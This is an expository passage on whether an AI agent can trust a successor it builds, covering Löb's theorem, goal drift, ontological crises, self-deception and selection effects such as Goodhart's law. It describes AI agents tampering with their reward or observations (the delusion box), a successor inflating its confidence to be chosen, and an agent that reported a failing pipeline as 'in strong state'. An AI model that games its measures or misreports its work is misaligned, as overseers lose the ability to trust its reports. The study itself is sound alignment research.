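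The resulting theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. One axiom states that all the main axioms are assertible, and capture shows that this axiom is assertible too. Inference preserves assertibility, because if A and A → B are both assertible then so is B. The theory can therefore prove, line by line, that the last line of any proof is assertible. This looks much like a theory proving its own soundness, but Löb's theorem does not forbid it, because the conclusion is "A is assertible" and not A.

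Weaver then adds the box rule, under which "A is assertible" licenses whatever A licenses. This rule settles the four cases. If the assistant has proved A, or the machine has proved that A is provable, then A is assertible. If A(n) is provable for every n, then every A(n) is assertible, and so is the general statement. If A is either true or provable, then A is assertible, by capture if it is true and by the theorem about theorems if it is provable.

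But the machine still hasn't shown that A is true. The predecessor is in the same position. It knows from the successor's design that any action b comes with a proof of b → G, and with Weaver's theory it can also prove that b → G is assertible. To conclude that b achieves G, it would need release, which is the same step from the successor's judgement to the truth that Löb's theorem blocked for provability. The box rule lets an agent act without taking that step.

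How much this matters depends on the axioms. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetical axioms are true, the theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic, and never proves that one is assertible. Consistent axioms are not enough for this guarantee. Weaver's example is ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent", which is false but, by Gödel's theorem, leads to no contradiction. The corresponding theory of assertibility proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Since 0 = 1 implies everything, the theory also proves that every sentence is assertible. The box rule then permits every action, so an agent that started from this axiom could write any numbers to the registers.

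Relying on a proof is also different from letting another agent act. Weaver points out that a machine using an assistant only has to accept a judgement about one particular action. A predecessor that delegates action has to vouch in advance for every judgement the successor might make. One answer is to forbid the successor to act and use it only to prove theorems, which makes it an assistant again. For an agent rewriting itself, this could mean placing some of its own code off limits.

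For successors that do act, Weaver offers another construction with constants. Say that G is assertible to depth 2 if it is assertible that G is assertible, and so on for greater depths. The predecessor may act when it has proved that its action makes G assertible to depth κ₁. The successor's licence is the same except that the depth is κ₂, and an axiom sets κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. The predecessor can then reason as follows:

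1. If the successor takes b, it has proved that b makes G assertible to depth κ₂.
2. Whatever the successor has proved is assertible.
3. Since the successor takes b, it is assertible that G is assertible to depth κ₂.
4. So G is assertible to depth κ₂ + 1, which is κ₁.

If the predecessor can also prove that the successor will take some action, it is allowed to activate the successor. The same argument works for the next successor, with κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on indefinitely, with all the agents using the same theory. No ordinary whole number can go down by one for ever without passing zero, but any single proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough κ₁ satisfies those. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. The predecessor has then proved that G is assertible to a very great depth, but it still has no way to derive G from that.

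### Belief in soundness held outside the logic

Morgan Rogers argues in a forum essay that trust does not require a proof of soundness. In Rogers's view, formulas have no meaning until an interpretation connects an agent's symbols to things in its surroundings, and whether the agent's reasoning is sound depends on that interpretation. Rogers gives the example of a chess player that doesn't know about castling, which will reach false conclusions about some positions even if its logic is faultless.

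On this view, an agent can't prove even that its own reasoning applies to the world, yet it acts on that reasoning all the time. It must already believe, outside the logic, that the logic is sound under a given interpretation. Rogers calls this a *metalogical belief* and compares the situation to Hume's problem of induction, which is that no purely logical argument justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. An agent with such a belief has the same reason to accept another agent's proof as to accept its own, provided that both use the same logic. The agent can't be certain of the belief but can test it. If a proof leads it to expect something that doesn't happen, it can revise its logic, its interpretation or its confidence.

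Abram Demski, who later worked on *Understanding Trust*, objected in the comments. If we add to the logic L the belief that L is sound, we get a stronger logic L′. An agent that uses L′ can trust one that uses L, but not one that uses L′ like itself. This is the first step of the chain from T+1 to T. The agent could instead adopt the belief "L, together with this very belief, is sound", but that makes any theory with enough arithmetic inconsistent.

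Rogers answered that the belief shouldn't become an axiom. A chess program chooses moves without containing a statement that its rules of chess are correct. Similarly, an agent's reasoning inside L stays unchanged, and the agent uses the belief only when it applies its conclusions to the world. The successor's metalogical beliefs don't matter as long as it acts only on valid proofs in L. It could even hold an inconsistent set of further beliefs.

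This didn't satisfy Demski, who asked what effect the belief has. If it changes neither the agent's proofs nor its rule for acting, then an agent with the belief behaves just like one without it, and will still refuse to build an equal successor. If it does change the rule, Rogers ought to say how. Demski also thought that accepting proofs wasn't enough to solve the original problem, which was whether an agent would rely on another for critical tasks. A successor that may act only on proofs in L, though its real reasoning is stronger, has lost part of its intelligence.

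Rogers replied that the problem was the definition of trust. People trust their own reasoning, so a definition under which an agent can't trust itself must be bad. The successor in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's argument acts only on proofs, so trusting its proofs is enough to trust its actions. Whether a real successor would follow that rule is an important question, but in Rogers's view it is a separate one, to which Löb's theorem is irrelevant.

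Much later, Demski returned to the discussion and conceded part of the point. Demski still hadn't understood Rogers's approach and hadn't reread the whole exchange, but thought it had been a mistake to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had claimed only that Löb's theorem seems at first to present an obstacle.

The theorem shows that an agent can't derive trust in an equal inside the theory it reasons in. Rogers seems right that this doesn't make such trust unreasonable. But Demski's demand for a design is also fair, and one can meet it much as Weaver does, by changing the licence. The predecessor could follow the rule "build the successor if you have proved that it acts only on valid proofs in L that its actions achieve G". Such an agent would build successors as strong as itself, trusting L on the basis of its designer's assurance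 or its own experience.

Even then, Rogers's argument extends trust only to agents that use the same logic under an interpretation the predecessor already relies on. The belief that L is sound gives the predecessor no reason to accept conclusions that depend on a new rule of inference or a new axiom about the registers, or conclusions from a successor that uses the symbol G for something else. Rogers does allow an agent to revise its logic when experience shows that logic to be unsound, but the agent then needs a new belief about the new logic, with its own evidence.

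### The price of dropping the demand

If the predecessor insists on proving its successor sound, it must, nonstandard constructions aside, reject every successor as strong as itself, including many that would have served it well. If it instead accepts a weaker basis for building one, such as the successor's ability to prove its case or a belief that its logic is reliable, it can build an equal. But it has not then established that the successor meets the three conditions on its goal, world model and checker. If the machine's manual is wrong about the write instruction, the successor's proof still succeeds and its action is still permitted, but the machine loses $1000.

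## When the successor represents the goal differently

Even with an accurate manual and a strict checker, a successor can lose the $1000 if it interprets the goal differently. Suppose it keeps the words "the sum is 8 and the product is 12" but reads them in *arithmetic modulo 16*, where two numbers count as equal if they differ by a multiple of 16. Computers often calculate this way. For example, an adder that keeps only four binary digits of its result can output only the numbers 0 to 15, so it starts again from 0 after 15, as a clock starts again after 12.

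The successor solves the same equation as before, (x − 2)(x − 6) = 0. In ordinary arithmetic a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so x must be 2 or 6. Modulo 16, every multiple of 16 counts as zero, so x can also be 10, which gives 8 × 4 = 32, or 14, which gives 12 × 8 = 96. The successor picks write(10, 14) and proves the licence for it:

- 10 + 14 = 24 = 16 + 8, which counts as 8.
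- 10 × 14 = 140 = 8 × 16 + 12, which counts as 12.

The successor is right about what the instruction does, and the proof is valid, so the successor meets the own-belief criterion. But the payment depends on ordinary arithmetic, in which 24 is not 8, so the predecessor loses $1000.

Only the goal condition fails here. It requires every pair that satisfies the successor's goal to satisfy the predecessor's. The converse holds, but 10 and 14 satisfy only the successor's goal. The fault may stay hidden for a long time, since a successor that searches upwards from zero finds 2 and 6 first and earns the $20. A successor that picks at random between the two pairs loses $490 on average.

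### How a goal representation can change

The successor could have come to this reading in several ways. In the simplest, someone edits the formula, replacing "x + y = 8" with "x + y leaves remainder 8 when divided by 16", and likewise for the product. The predecessor can find the edit by comparing the two texts. A different text isn't always a different goal, since "the numbers are 2 and 6, in either order" describes the original goal perfectly well. But if the predecessor understands both formulas, it can try to prove that the new one implies the old one, and here it would find the counterexample. (Some agents would welcome an easier formula: *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) describes agents that judge the future by the utility function they will have after the change.)

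The formula can also stay the same while its terms come to refer to something else. Suppose the symbol "+" in the program stands for whatever the computer's adder does. If an engineer moves the program to a computer with a four-digit adder, the unchanged text expresses a different goal. Similarly, swapping two cables could change what "the first register" refers to. Comparing the program's text before and after would not reveal either change.

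Finally, the successor may adopt a new *ontology*, an account of what things and states the world contains, in which the old terms have no exact counterpart. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its goal defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it no longer knows which states to aim for.

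One could avoid this crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximise the values in its reward channel, works this way. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the reward is only a proxy for the changes the builders want, and the agent may manipulate the reward. An agent whose goal is to see "$20" on a display could stick a label over the display.

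An agent can sometimes keep its goal when its ontology changes. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models, which describe things like tables and chairs, so people can keep their values even when their knowledge of atoms and quarks changes radically. Likewise, the road-builder can keep its goal when it learns that stone is mostly empty space, but it would need a new one if its new model no longer contained roads. Demski and Garrabrant leave open what happens to values when the high-level models themselves change.

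### De Blanc's translation procedure

De Blanc proposes to translate the goal by matching how the two models behave. Each model has a finite number of states, which the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step, the agent's action and the model's current state determine the probability of each next state, and the next state determines the probability of each observation.

Let O₀ be the old model, with a utility function U₀, and let O₁ be the new one. The procedure looks for a map φ that assigns to each state of O₁ a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states that it might correspond to:

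U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) × U₀(t)

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a map in the opposite direction and measures how well each model can simulate the other. The old model simulates the new one by translating the new model's current state into its own terms, predicting the effect of an action, and translating the result back. This result should be as close as possible to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold with the models exchanged, and the two should also predict similar observations. De Blanc scores each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A search program then adjusts both maps to make the total as small as it can.

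De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The table shows the best map that de Blanc's program found, with the resulting utilities. The last column shows how the same map would translate a different goal, standing in the second place from the left.

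| Place in the new corridor | Counterpart in the old corridor | Utility, if the goal is the right end | Utility, if the goal is the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the agent should still go to the right end, as one would expect. But the models match only roughly. If the agent steps right from the middle, the new model puts it in the fourth place for certain, while going through the old model gives that place a probability of only about 0.36. No map could match the two corridors exactly, since one takes three steps to cross and the other takes four.

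The second goal shows how much the procedure can leave to choice, including whether the agent should count the middle place as half a success. If it does, and each step carried a penalty of 0.6, an agent in the middle would stay there, because moving to the second place would gain it only about 0.5. Nothing in the original goal supports that decision or rules it out.

The map also depends on how it is computed. In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when the two distributions are swapped. Another thought it was too early to look for specific algorithms because the subject involves so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc's program also found several local optima, maps that no small adjustment would improve, and the table gives the best result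 of ten runs. A successor that stopped at a different optimum might have ended up with a different goal. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and limits it to small finite models with a fixed set of actions and observations.

Two maps can both score perfectly and still give the successor different goals. Suppose the corridor example also includes a lamp in a sealed room. The agent has a switch that toggles the lamp, but it can never see the lamp. It believes the lamp is off and wants it on. A map that exchanges "on" and "off" predicts every movement and observation exactly as well as one that doesn't, and the names of the states can't be used to choose between them because de Blanc requires the map to ignore names. The successor presses the switch under one map and leaves it alone under the other.

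### Sentences do not fix their own interpretation

The lamp is an example of a general problem in the philosophy of language. An *interpretation* of a language assigns a thing to each name and a set of things to each general term. Hilary Putnam (1980) argues in *Models and Reality* that no set of sentences singles out one interpretation. If "cat" referred to dogs and "dog" to cats, and all the other words were adjusted to match, every sentence would keep its truth value. Even a complete list of true sentences would therefore not show which interpretation a speaker has in mind.

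Putnam also has a more powerful version of the argument, which starts from any consistent theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* assumes that the theory is in first-order logic, that the world is infinite and that the theory implies as much. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Since the theory is consistent, it has a model, a collection of objects and an interpretation that together make all its sentences true. The objects might all be numbers.
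2. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, the theory also has a model with exactly as many objects as the world contains.
3. Pair each of these objects with a thing in the world, and let every term refer to the things paired with its referents in the model.
4. Under this interpretation, the theory is true of the world.

David Lewis points out in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the argument hardly needs these theorems. A consistent theory has some model by definition, and a world with enough things in it can supply a copy of that model.

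Adding observations does not remove this freedom of interpretation. Putnam grants that every observational term must apply correctly to everything people can observe, but some interpretation still meets this requirement and makes the theory true while its other terms refer to almost anything. Putnam applies the point to computers as well. If a machine's understanding of its internal language consists of a program that refers only to what is inside the machine, it is hard to see how the machine's terms could refer to anything outside.

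So a predecessor can't tell that its successor shares its goal just by finding the same sentences in both. But reinterpreting an agent's words doesn't change what the agent does. An exact copy running on the same hardware with the same cables will write 2 and 6 however we interpret "the first register". The successor that works modulo 16 is dangerous because it calculates differently, and Putnam's argument doesn't imply that any successor will do that.

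### Sensors and causal contact

An obvious reply to Putnam is that words refer to things by being causally related to them. On this view, the successor's term "the first register" refers to a particular memory cell because signals from that cell reach the successor through a cable. Putnam answers that offering a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory", because the theory's sentences contain the word "causes", which needs an interpretation like any other word.

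Lewis thinks this misunderstands the proposal. A correct interpretation has to satisfy the causal constraint itself, not just make a theory about the constraint true. In the register example, the cable connects the successor to one memory cell and not to a dog, whether or not the successor has a sentence about cables. Lewis himself prefers a different constraint, on which some classes of things, such as silver objects, are more natural than arbitrary collections and therefore more eligible as referents. On either view, something outside the agent's sentences helps determine what they mean.

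Putnam also holds that words have meaning. In his view, using a language already includes interpreting it, and to understand a sentence is to have mastered ways of verifying it. A predecessor could accept this and still learn from the dispute that, besides reading the formula, it should find out what the successor's symbols are connected to and how the successor establishes that a sum is 8.

Lewis seems right that causal contact excludes the wildest interpretations, but such contact also explains how an unchanged formula can acquire a new meaning. On one causal theory that Putnam discusses, a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that contain it. If a successor practises for years on a simulation of the machine, so that most of its beliefs about "the registers" come from the simulation, then on this theory it could correctly judge that the registers contain 2 and 6 while the real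 ones remain untouched. Lewis considers a similar case, a brain in a vat that receives all its experiences from a computer. When the brain thinks "I am in Vienna", it may be right, because its word "Vienna" refers to part of the program.

According to *externalist* theories, meaning depends partly on an agent's surroundings. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) uses these theories to interpret AI systems, and its concluding chapter urges philosophers to give more attention to the fact that such systems have certain kinds of dynamic goals.

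### What shared axioms and observations exclude

The best defence against reinterpretation is to require the successor to share its predecessor's axioms and to agree with it about what they both observe. This works better than Putnam's argument might suggest. Suppose the successor accepts the same axioms for "+" and uses the same "+" in its goal. Ordinary arithmetic proves that 24 is not 8, so the successor's checker will reject the claim that 10 and 14 add up to 8. Ordinary arithmetic also proves that 2 and 6 are the only numbers that meet the goal, so no other pair can meet it under any interpretation that makes the axioms true.

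But the axioms constrain only the terms that occur in them. The successor could accept all of ordinary arithmetic and also have a separate term, "register sum", for the output of its four-digit adder. A successor whose goal uses that term can prove, without contradiction, that 10 + 14 = 24 and that the register sum of 10 and 14 is 8.

Shared observations may not expose the difference. Suppose the predecessor tests whether the successor agrees with it about which pairs meet the goal. They agree on all 100 ordered pairs of the numbers 0 to 9. Of the 256 ordered pairs of the numbers 0 to 15, they disagree only on (10, 14) and (14, 10). A predecessor that knows what to look for can test those pairs directly, but if it knew every way a smarter successor might misread the goal, it would need this kind of test less.

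The successor can also get 10 and 14 without changing any arithmetic. Some computers store a number by first adding a fixed amount to it. If the successor adds 8, it stores 2 as 10 and 6 as 14. It subtracts 8 when it reads the registers, so it records that they contain 2 and 6, which is correct in its sense of "contains". The payment mechanism reads the registers without subtracting and finds 10 and 14. The two agents can agree on every sentence of arithmetic and every sentence in their observation records. They would discover the difference only by reading the same register and comparing results.

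One could also describe this successor as sharing its predecessor's goal but holding a false belief about the write instruction. This description uses "contains" in the predecessor's sense, while the earlier one uses it in the successor's. The numbers in the registers and the $1000 loss are the same under both descriptions, but whether the successor has a changed goal or a false world model depends partly on how one interprets its words.

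### Refinement and drift

Not every change in a goal representation is a failure. "A paved way runs from the village to the city" leaves open whether gravel counts as paving and whether a road that floods every April counts as a way. The successor has to decide such questions when it reaches the river. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), on the principles people give to AI systems, argues that even a clearly stated general principle may not determine how to apply it in a particular case. If a predecessor forbade its successor to interpret the goal, the successor might therefore be unable to act without disobeying.

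One can roughly distinguish refinement from drift by sorting outcomes into those the predecessor would clearly count as successes, those it would clearly count as failures, and those it has left open. A *refinement* decides some of the open cases and leaves the rest unchanged, while *drift* counts a clear failure as a success. For example, the successor may be refining the goal if it decides that packed gravel counts as paving, but it has changed the goal if it decides that a muddy track counts once frost has hardened it.

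This distinction isn't quite enough. A successor could settle every open question in whichever way saves the most stone, and build a narrow gravel road that is under water for part of the year. It would have admitted no clear failure, yet the predecessor might reasonably complain that this wasn't what it wanted a road for. Small decisions like these can also add up over several generations.

New knowledge can require such decisions too. Lewis mentions Hartry Field's example of "mass" in Newton's physics. Relativity offers two candidates for what the word referred to, and only one of them increases with an object's speed. An agent that has to keep a particle's mass below some limit would need to control the particle's speed only if "mass" means that one. Newton's physics gives no reason to prefer either reading, so it would be odd to accuse a successor of drift for choosing one.

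A predecessor might even intend its goal to change as knowledge improves. Lewis imagines a detective who uses the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever fits the best theory the investigation could ever reach, rather than the present one. The detective can then revise the description completely and still be referring to the same person. But this works only if the revisions follow the evidence and the standards of good detective work. Rewriting the description to fit a convenient suspect would not improve the theory of the murders.

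The own-belief criterion cannot detect this difference. Suppose two predecessors build the same successor, the one that works modulo 16. The first is rewarded according to ordinary arithmetic. The second has always looked after four-digit counters, and by "sum" it has always meant the number the counter shows, although it never wrote this down. The modular formula is drift for the first predecessor, but for the second it only makes the old goal explicit. The criterion depends only on the successor's goal representation, world model, checker and actions, which are the same in both cases, so it must give the same verdict.

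To tell the cases apart, a predecessor has to supply information of its own, such as its past judgements about particular pairs or its reasons for wanting the numbers. Questioning the predecessor further may help, but its answers can depend on who asks and how. MIRI compares the successor to an adult trying to help a toddler. The adult can make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions.

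## When the successor's picture of the world changes

A successor that keeps its predecessor's goal and a strict checker can still lose the $1000 if it is wrong about the machine. Suppose each register stores one more than the number an agent writes to it, but the successor's world model still contains the statement that write(x, y) puts x in the first register and y in the second. The successor solves the equation as before, picks write(2, 6) and proves the licence for it. The registers then hold 3 and 7, which add up to 10 and multiply to 21.

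The successor meets the own-belief criterion because its checker accepted a valid proof from its world model. Only the world-model condition fails. The right instruction was write(1, 5), and a better informed successor would have reached it by the same algebra. The two agents also mean the same thing by their words, unlike when the successor stored its numbers with 8 added. If they both read the first register, they will find a 3 there and agree that the action failed. But if the predecessor has the same false belief about the write instruction, it won't find the error by comparing the two world models before the action.

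### Why the predecessor cannot freeze the world model

If a predecessor copied its true world model into the successor and forbade any change, the successor couldn't learn, and learning is part of what makes it useful, as when only the successor could read the machine's manual. Demski and Garrabrant also note that an agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment, so it can't start with a complete model. A successor with a frozen false model would write 2 and 6, read 3 and 7, and then write 2 and 6 again. Even a true model goes out of date if someone replaces the machine.

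Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extend their formalism to environments that an agent knows only in part. The argument for trust needs another premise there, because the successor's proofs start from its observations as well as its axioms. Let o be a sentence that records what the successor has observed. The successor's licence for an action b is now "if o is true and the successor takes b, then G", and the predecessor has to argue as follows:

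1. If the successor records o and takes b, it has proved this licence.
2. Whatever the successor has proved is true.
3. Whatever the successor records is true.
4. So if the successor records o and takes b, then G.

The second line is the soundness step, with all its difficulties. The third is an assumption about sensors, which logic cannot establish.

For example, the predecessor could replace the false axiom with a weaker one: "write(x, y) stores x + k and y + k, for some fixed number k". Suppose the successor may make trial writes before the payment. It writes 0, reads 1, concludes that k is 1, and proves that write(1, 5) achieves the goal. The predecessor doesn't need to know k, but it must assume that k stays the same and that the display is accurate. If the display shows one less than the register contains, the successor reads 0, concludes that k is 0, and runs write(2, 6), which stores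 3 and 7.

A successor that weighs probabilities can learn about the offset gradually. Suppose it considers two hypotheses, no offset and an offset of one, and gives the offset a probability of 0.01. It also believes that the display is right 98% of the time and shows one too many the other 2%, with independent errors. It then writes 0 three times and reads 1 each time. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, the probability of an offset rises to 0.33 after one reading, 0.96 after two and 0.999 after three. Since writing is worthwhile only when this probability is above about 0.9804, the successor waits for the third reading and then writes 1 and 5.

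If the successor had given the offset a probability of exactly zero, no number of readings would have raised that probability, and the successor would have blamed the display every time. Demski and Garrabrant use the term *realizability* for the assumption that the true environment is among the possibilities an agent considers. Many guarantees about learning depend on this assumption, and an agent that is smaller than its environment can't rely on it.

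### Better beliefs and honest mistakes

The procedure that taught the successor about the offset can also mislead it. Suppose the registers work properly and the display always shows one too many. The successor starts out almost certain that there is no offset, which is correct. After the same three readings, it is almost certain that there is one, writes 1 and 5, and loses $1000. Its arithmetic is correct, but it treats the three readings as independent when a single fault produced them all.

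Both successors revised their beliefs by the same rule and the same amount, then acted on the revised beliefs, so both meet the own-belief criterion. To tell them apart, the predecessor would need to know how the display is connected to the registers. The predecessor could also require the successor to check the display against a second instrument before relying on it.

Honest mistakes can last a long time if an agent doesn't look for evidence against its plan. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests language-model agents on real AI research problems, describes an agent trying to improve how a learning system reuses stored experience. The agent reported that its pipeline was "in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the existing method's was 3395. It made its optimistic predictions after changing code or starting new jobs, without first comparing its results with the existing method's.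 When intermediate results were poor, the tested agents blamed the settings or the length of training and kept to their approach. A successor like this can have all the evidence it needs and still not correct its world model.

### Beliefs that depend on the agent's own actions

So far the successor has not altered its readings, but a capable agent may be able to. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study this possibility with an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, which every observation passes through before it reaches the agent. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world and a program for the box, which can replace the observation with anything the agent likes. At first the box passes every observation on unchanged.

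Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent, all modelled on AIXI:

- The **reinforcement-learning agent** receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and tries to maximise it. It uses the box to set the reward to 1.
- The **goal-seeking agent** has a goal defined by its observations and prefers to reach it soon. It uses the box to produce the observations that count as success.
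- The **prediction-seeking agent** tries to predict its next observation correctly. It makes the box output a predictable sequence.
- The **knowledge-seeking agent** tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It doesn't use the box consistently, because observations that it has written itself tell it nothing about the world outside.

The reinforcement-learning and goal-seeking agents don't need to be sure that the box exists. If P is the probability that it does, and r is the average reward the reinforcement-learning agent expects without it, that agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not before. When r is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds. The goal-seeking agent's threshold can be much lower. Each step of delay halves the value of its goal, so if the box can produce the right observations in three steps and reaching the goal without it takes ten, a probability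 above 1/128 is enough. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not full theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

Not all of these agents deceive themselves. The reinforcement-learning agent alters only its reward, can still see the rest of the world, and correctly predicts that its reward will be 1. If a predecessor gave it reward as a stand-in for the goal of a finished road, the successor's beliefs may all be true, but the goal condition fails. Ring and Orseau note that the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, would not prevent the use of the box. The proof would concern the program's own measure of improvement, which the box does increase.

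A successor whose goal concerns the registers themselves has less reason to use the box. If it understands that it has set the display to show 2 and 6, it also understands that the display no longer gives it any information about the registers. Demski and Garrabrant describe a related remedy by Daniel Dewey, in which the agent uses its present measure of success to evaluate the expected outcome of each plan. A plan to rig the measure then scores badly. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining utility over the agent's model of the world for the same reason, but adds that the model must be accurate. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. The remedy therefore removes the incentive for self-deception but does not prevent honest mistakes.

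An agent can also keep a false belief by avoiding the evidence against it. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that tries only to keep its own program intact. If it comes to believe that a certain action is likely enough to delete the program for one step, it will never try that action again. It will therefore never find out if the world changes and the action becomes harmless.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a stranger case, in which an agent's choice makes a harmful belief true. The agent can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof of some statement about what it would get from each choice. If it proves a statement on which the $5 is better, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

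1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's theory can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves P.

The agent takes the $5, which leaves it $5 worse off than if it had taken the $10. None of its beliefs are false, and experience can't correct it because it never takes the $10.

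### Choosing successors by their own estimates

A predecessor often has to choose among several possible successors. Suppose it has two designs for a road-builder. Design A predicts that it will finish a road with probability 0.80, and it does finish 80% of its roads. Design B predicts 0.99 but finishes only 50%. A cautious predecessor might accept only designs that predict a probability of at least 0.95, which would admit B and reject A.

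Raising the threshold makes the problem worse. Suppose 90 candidates are like A and ten are like B. With a threshold of 0.75, every candidate passes, and a successor picked at random finishes a road 77% of the time. With a threshold of 0.95, only the ten overconfident designs pass, and the figure falls to 50%. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) describes a similar effect in statistics, where researchers who look only at statistically significant results overestimate effect sizes, more so as the studies get weaker.

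Real agents can be as overconfident as design B. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, then asked a second agent built on the same model to review each solution and estimate the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate after review | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
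| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A predecessor that picked the model that rated its own work highest would have picked the one that succeeded least often. Gemini's estimates before starting a task averaged 99%, above the 0.95 threshold. Three models are too few to show that more confident models generally succeed less often, but they do show that a threshold on an agent's own estimate can select for confidence rather than success.

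### When every estimate is unbiased

Design B overestimates itself systematically, but selection causes trouble even without such a design. Let V be a design's true value and ε the error in its estimate of itself, so the estimate is X = V + ε. Suppose V and ε are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. Then a design that estimates itself at x has an expected true value of

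x × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(ε)) = x/2.

So a design that estimates its own value at 3 is worth 1.5 on average, because here real quality and upward error contribute equally to a high estimate.

The result also holds without the normal distribution if V and ε are independent and have the same distribution with mean zero, because value and error are then interchangeable in the estimate. Equal variance alone isn't enough. If every design were worth either 1 or −1, for example, no design could be worth 1.5, whatever its estimate.

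*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect. If a decision-maker takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so that is the average disappointment. With 30 options, the average disappointment is around 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

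The effect shrinks when some options are better than others, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes a simulation error and raises the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. The decision-maker still picks the best option 73% of the time. A predecessor that chooses by estimates can therefore choose well and still overestimate the value of its choice.

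### Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse is one form of *Goodhart's law*, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four forms and treat the optimizer's curse as the *regressional* one, which occurs whenever a measure and a goal are imperfectly correlated. Their example is picking basketball players by height. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest are usually less exceptional at basketball than in height.

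In the *causal* form, an agent changes the measure without affecting the goal, like someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Confident road-builders might finish more roads because good maps make them both confident and successful. If a predecessor adjusts a successor to report higher confidence, the successor's maps don't improve, so the change doesn't help it finish more roads.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when strong selection picks out cases unlike those in which the measure worked. Estimates between 0.5 and 0.9 may follow actual success closely, while an estimate of 0.9999 may come only from designs with an axiom like "whatever I do, a road results". In *adversarial* Goodhart, agents manipulate the measure, as when a successor reports high confidence in order to be built. Demski and Garrabrant say that the forms tend to appear in sequence as optimisation increases, from regressional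 to adversarial, so solving the early ones doesn't protect against the later ones.

How much harm selection can do depends on how often very large errors occur. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that if goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the expected value of the goal keeps rising as selection becomes stricter. They call this case benign, although the correlation between measure and goal falls towards zero among the selected options. They also construct a case with a *heavy-tailed* error, which takes extreme values far more often than a normal one. In that case, high estimates come almost entirely from error, and the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum.

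*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the harm can even grow without limit when the error averages zero. It suggests that with some heavy-tailed errors, selecting less than about the top half of candidates can be counterproductive, even if the measure's correlation with the goal is 0.9.

The error can also depend on the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Estimates for options worth between −1 and 1 have a variance of 4 around the true value, and all other estimates are perfect. Every estimate is unbiased, but an estimate of 8 almost certainly belongs to a mediocre option with a large error, because options truly worth 8 are far rarer. Stricter selection doesn't help. If ordinary designs are bad at judging themselves and excellent designs are good at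 it, the highest estimates will come from ordinary designs.

### Correcting the estimates, and testing them

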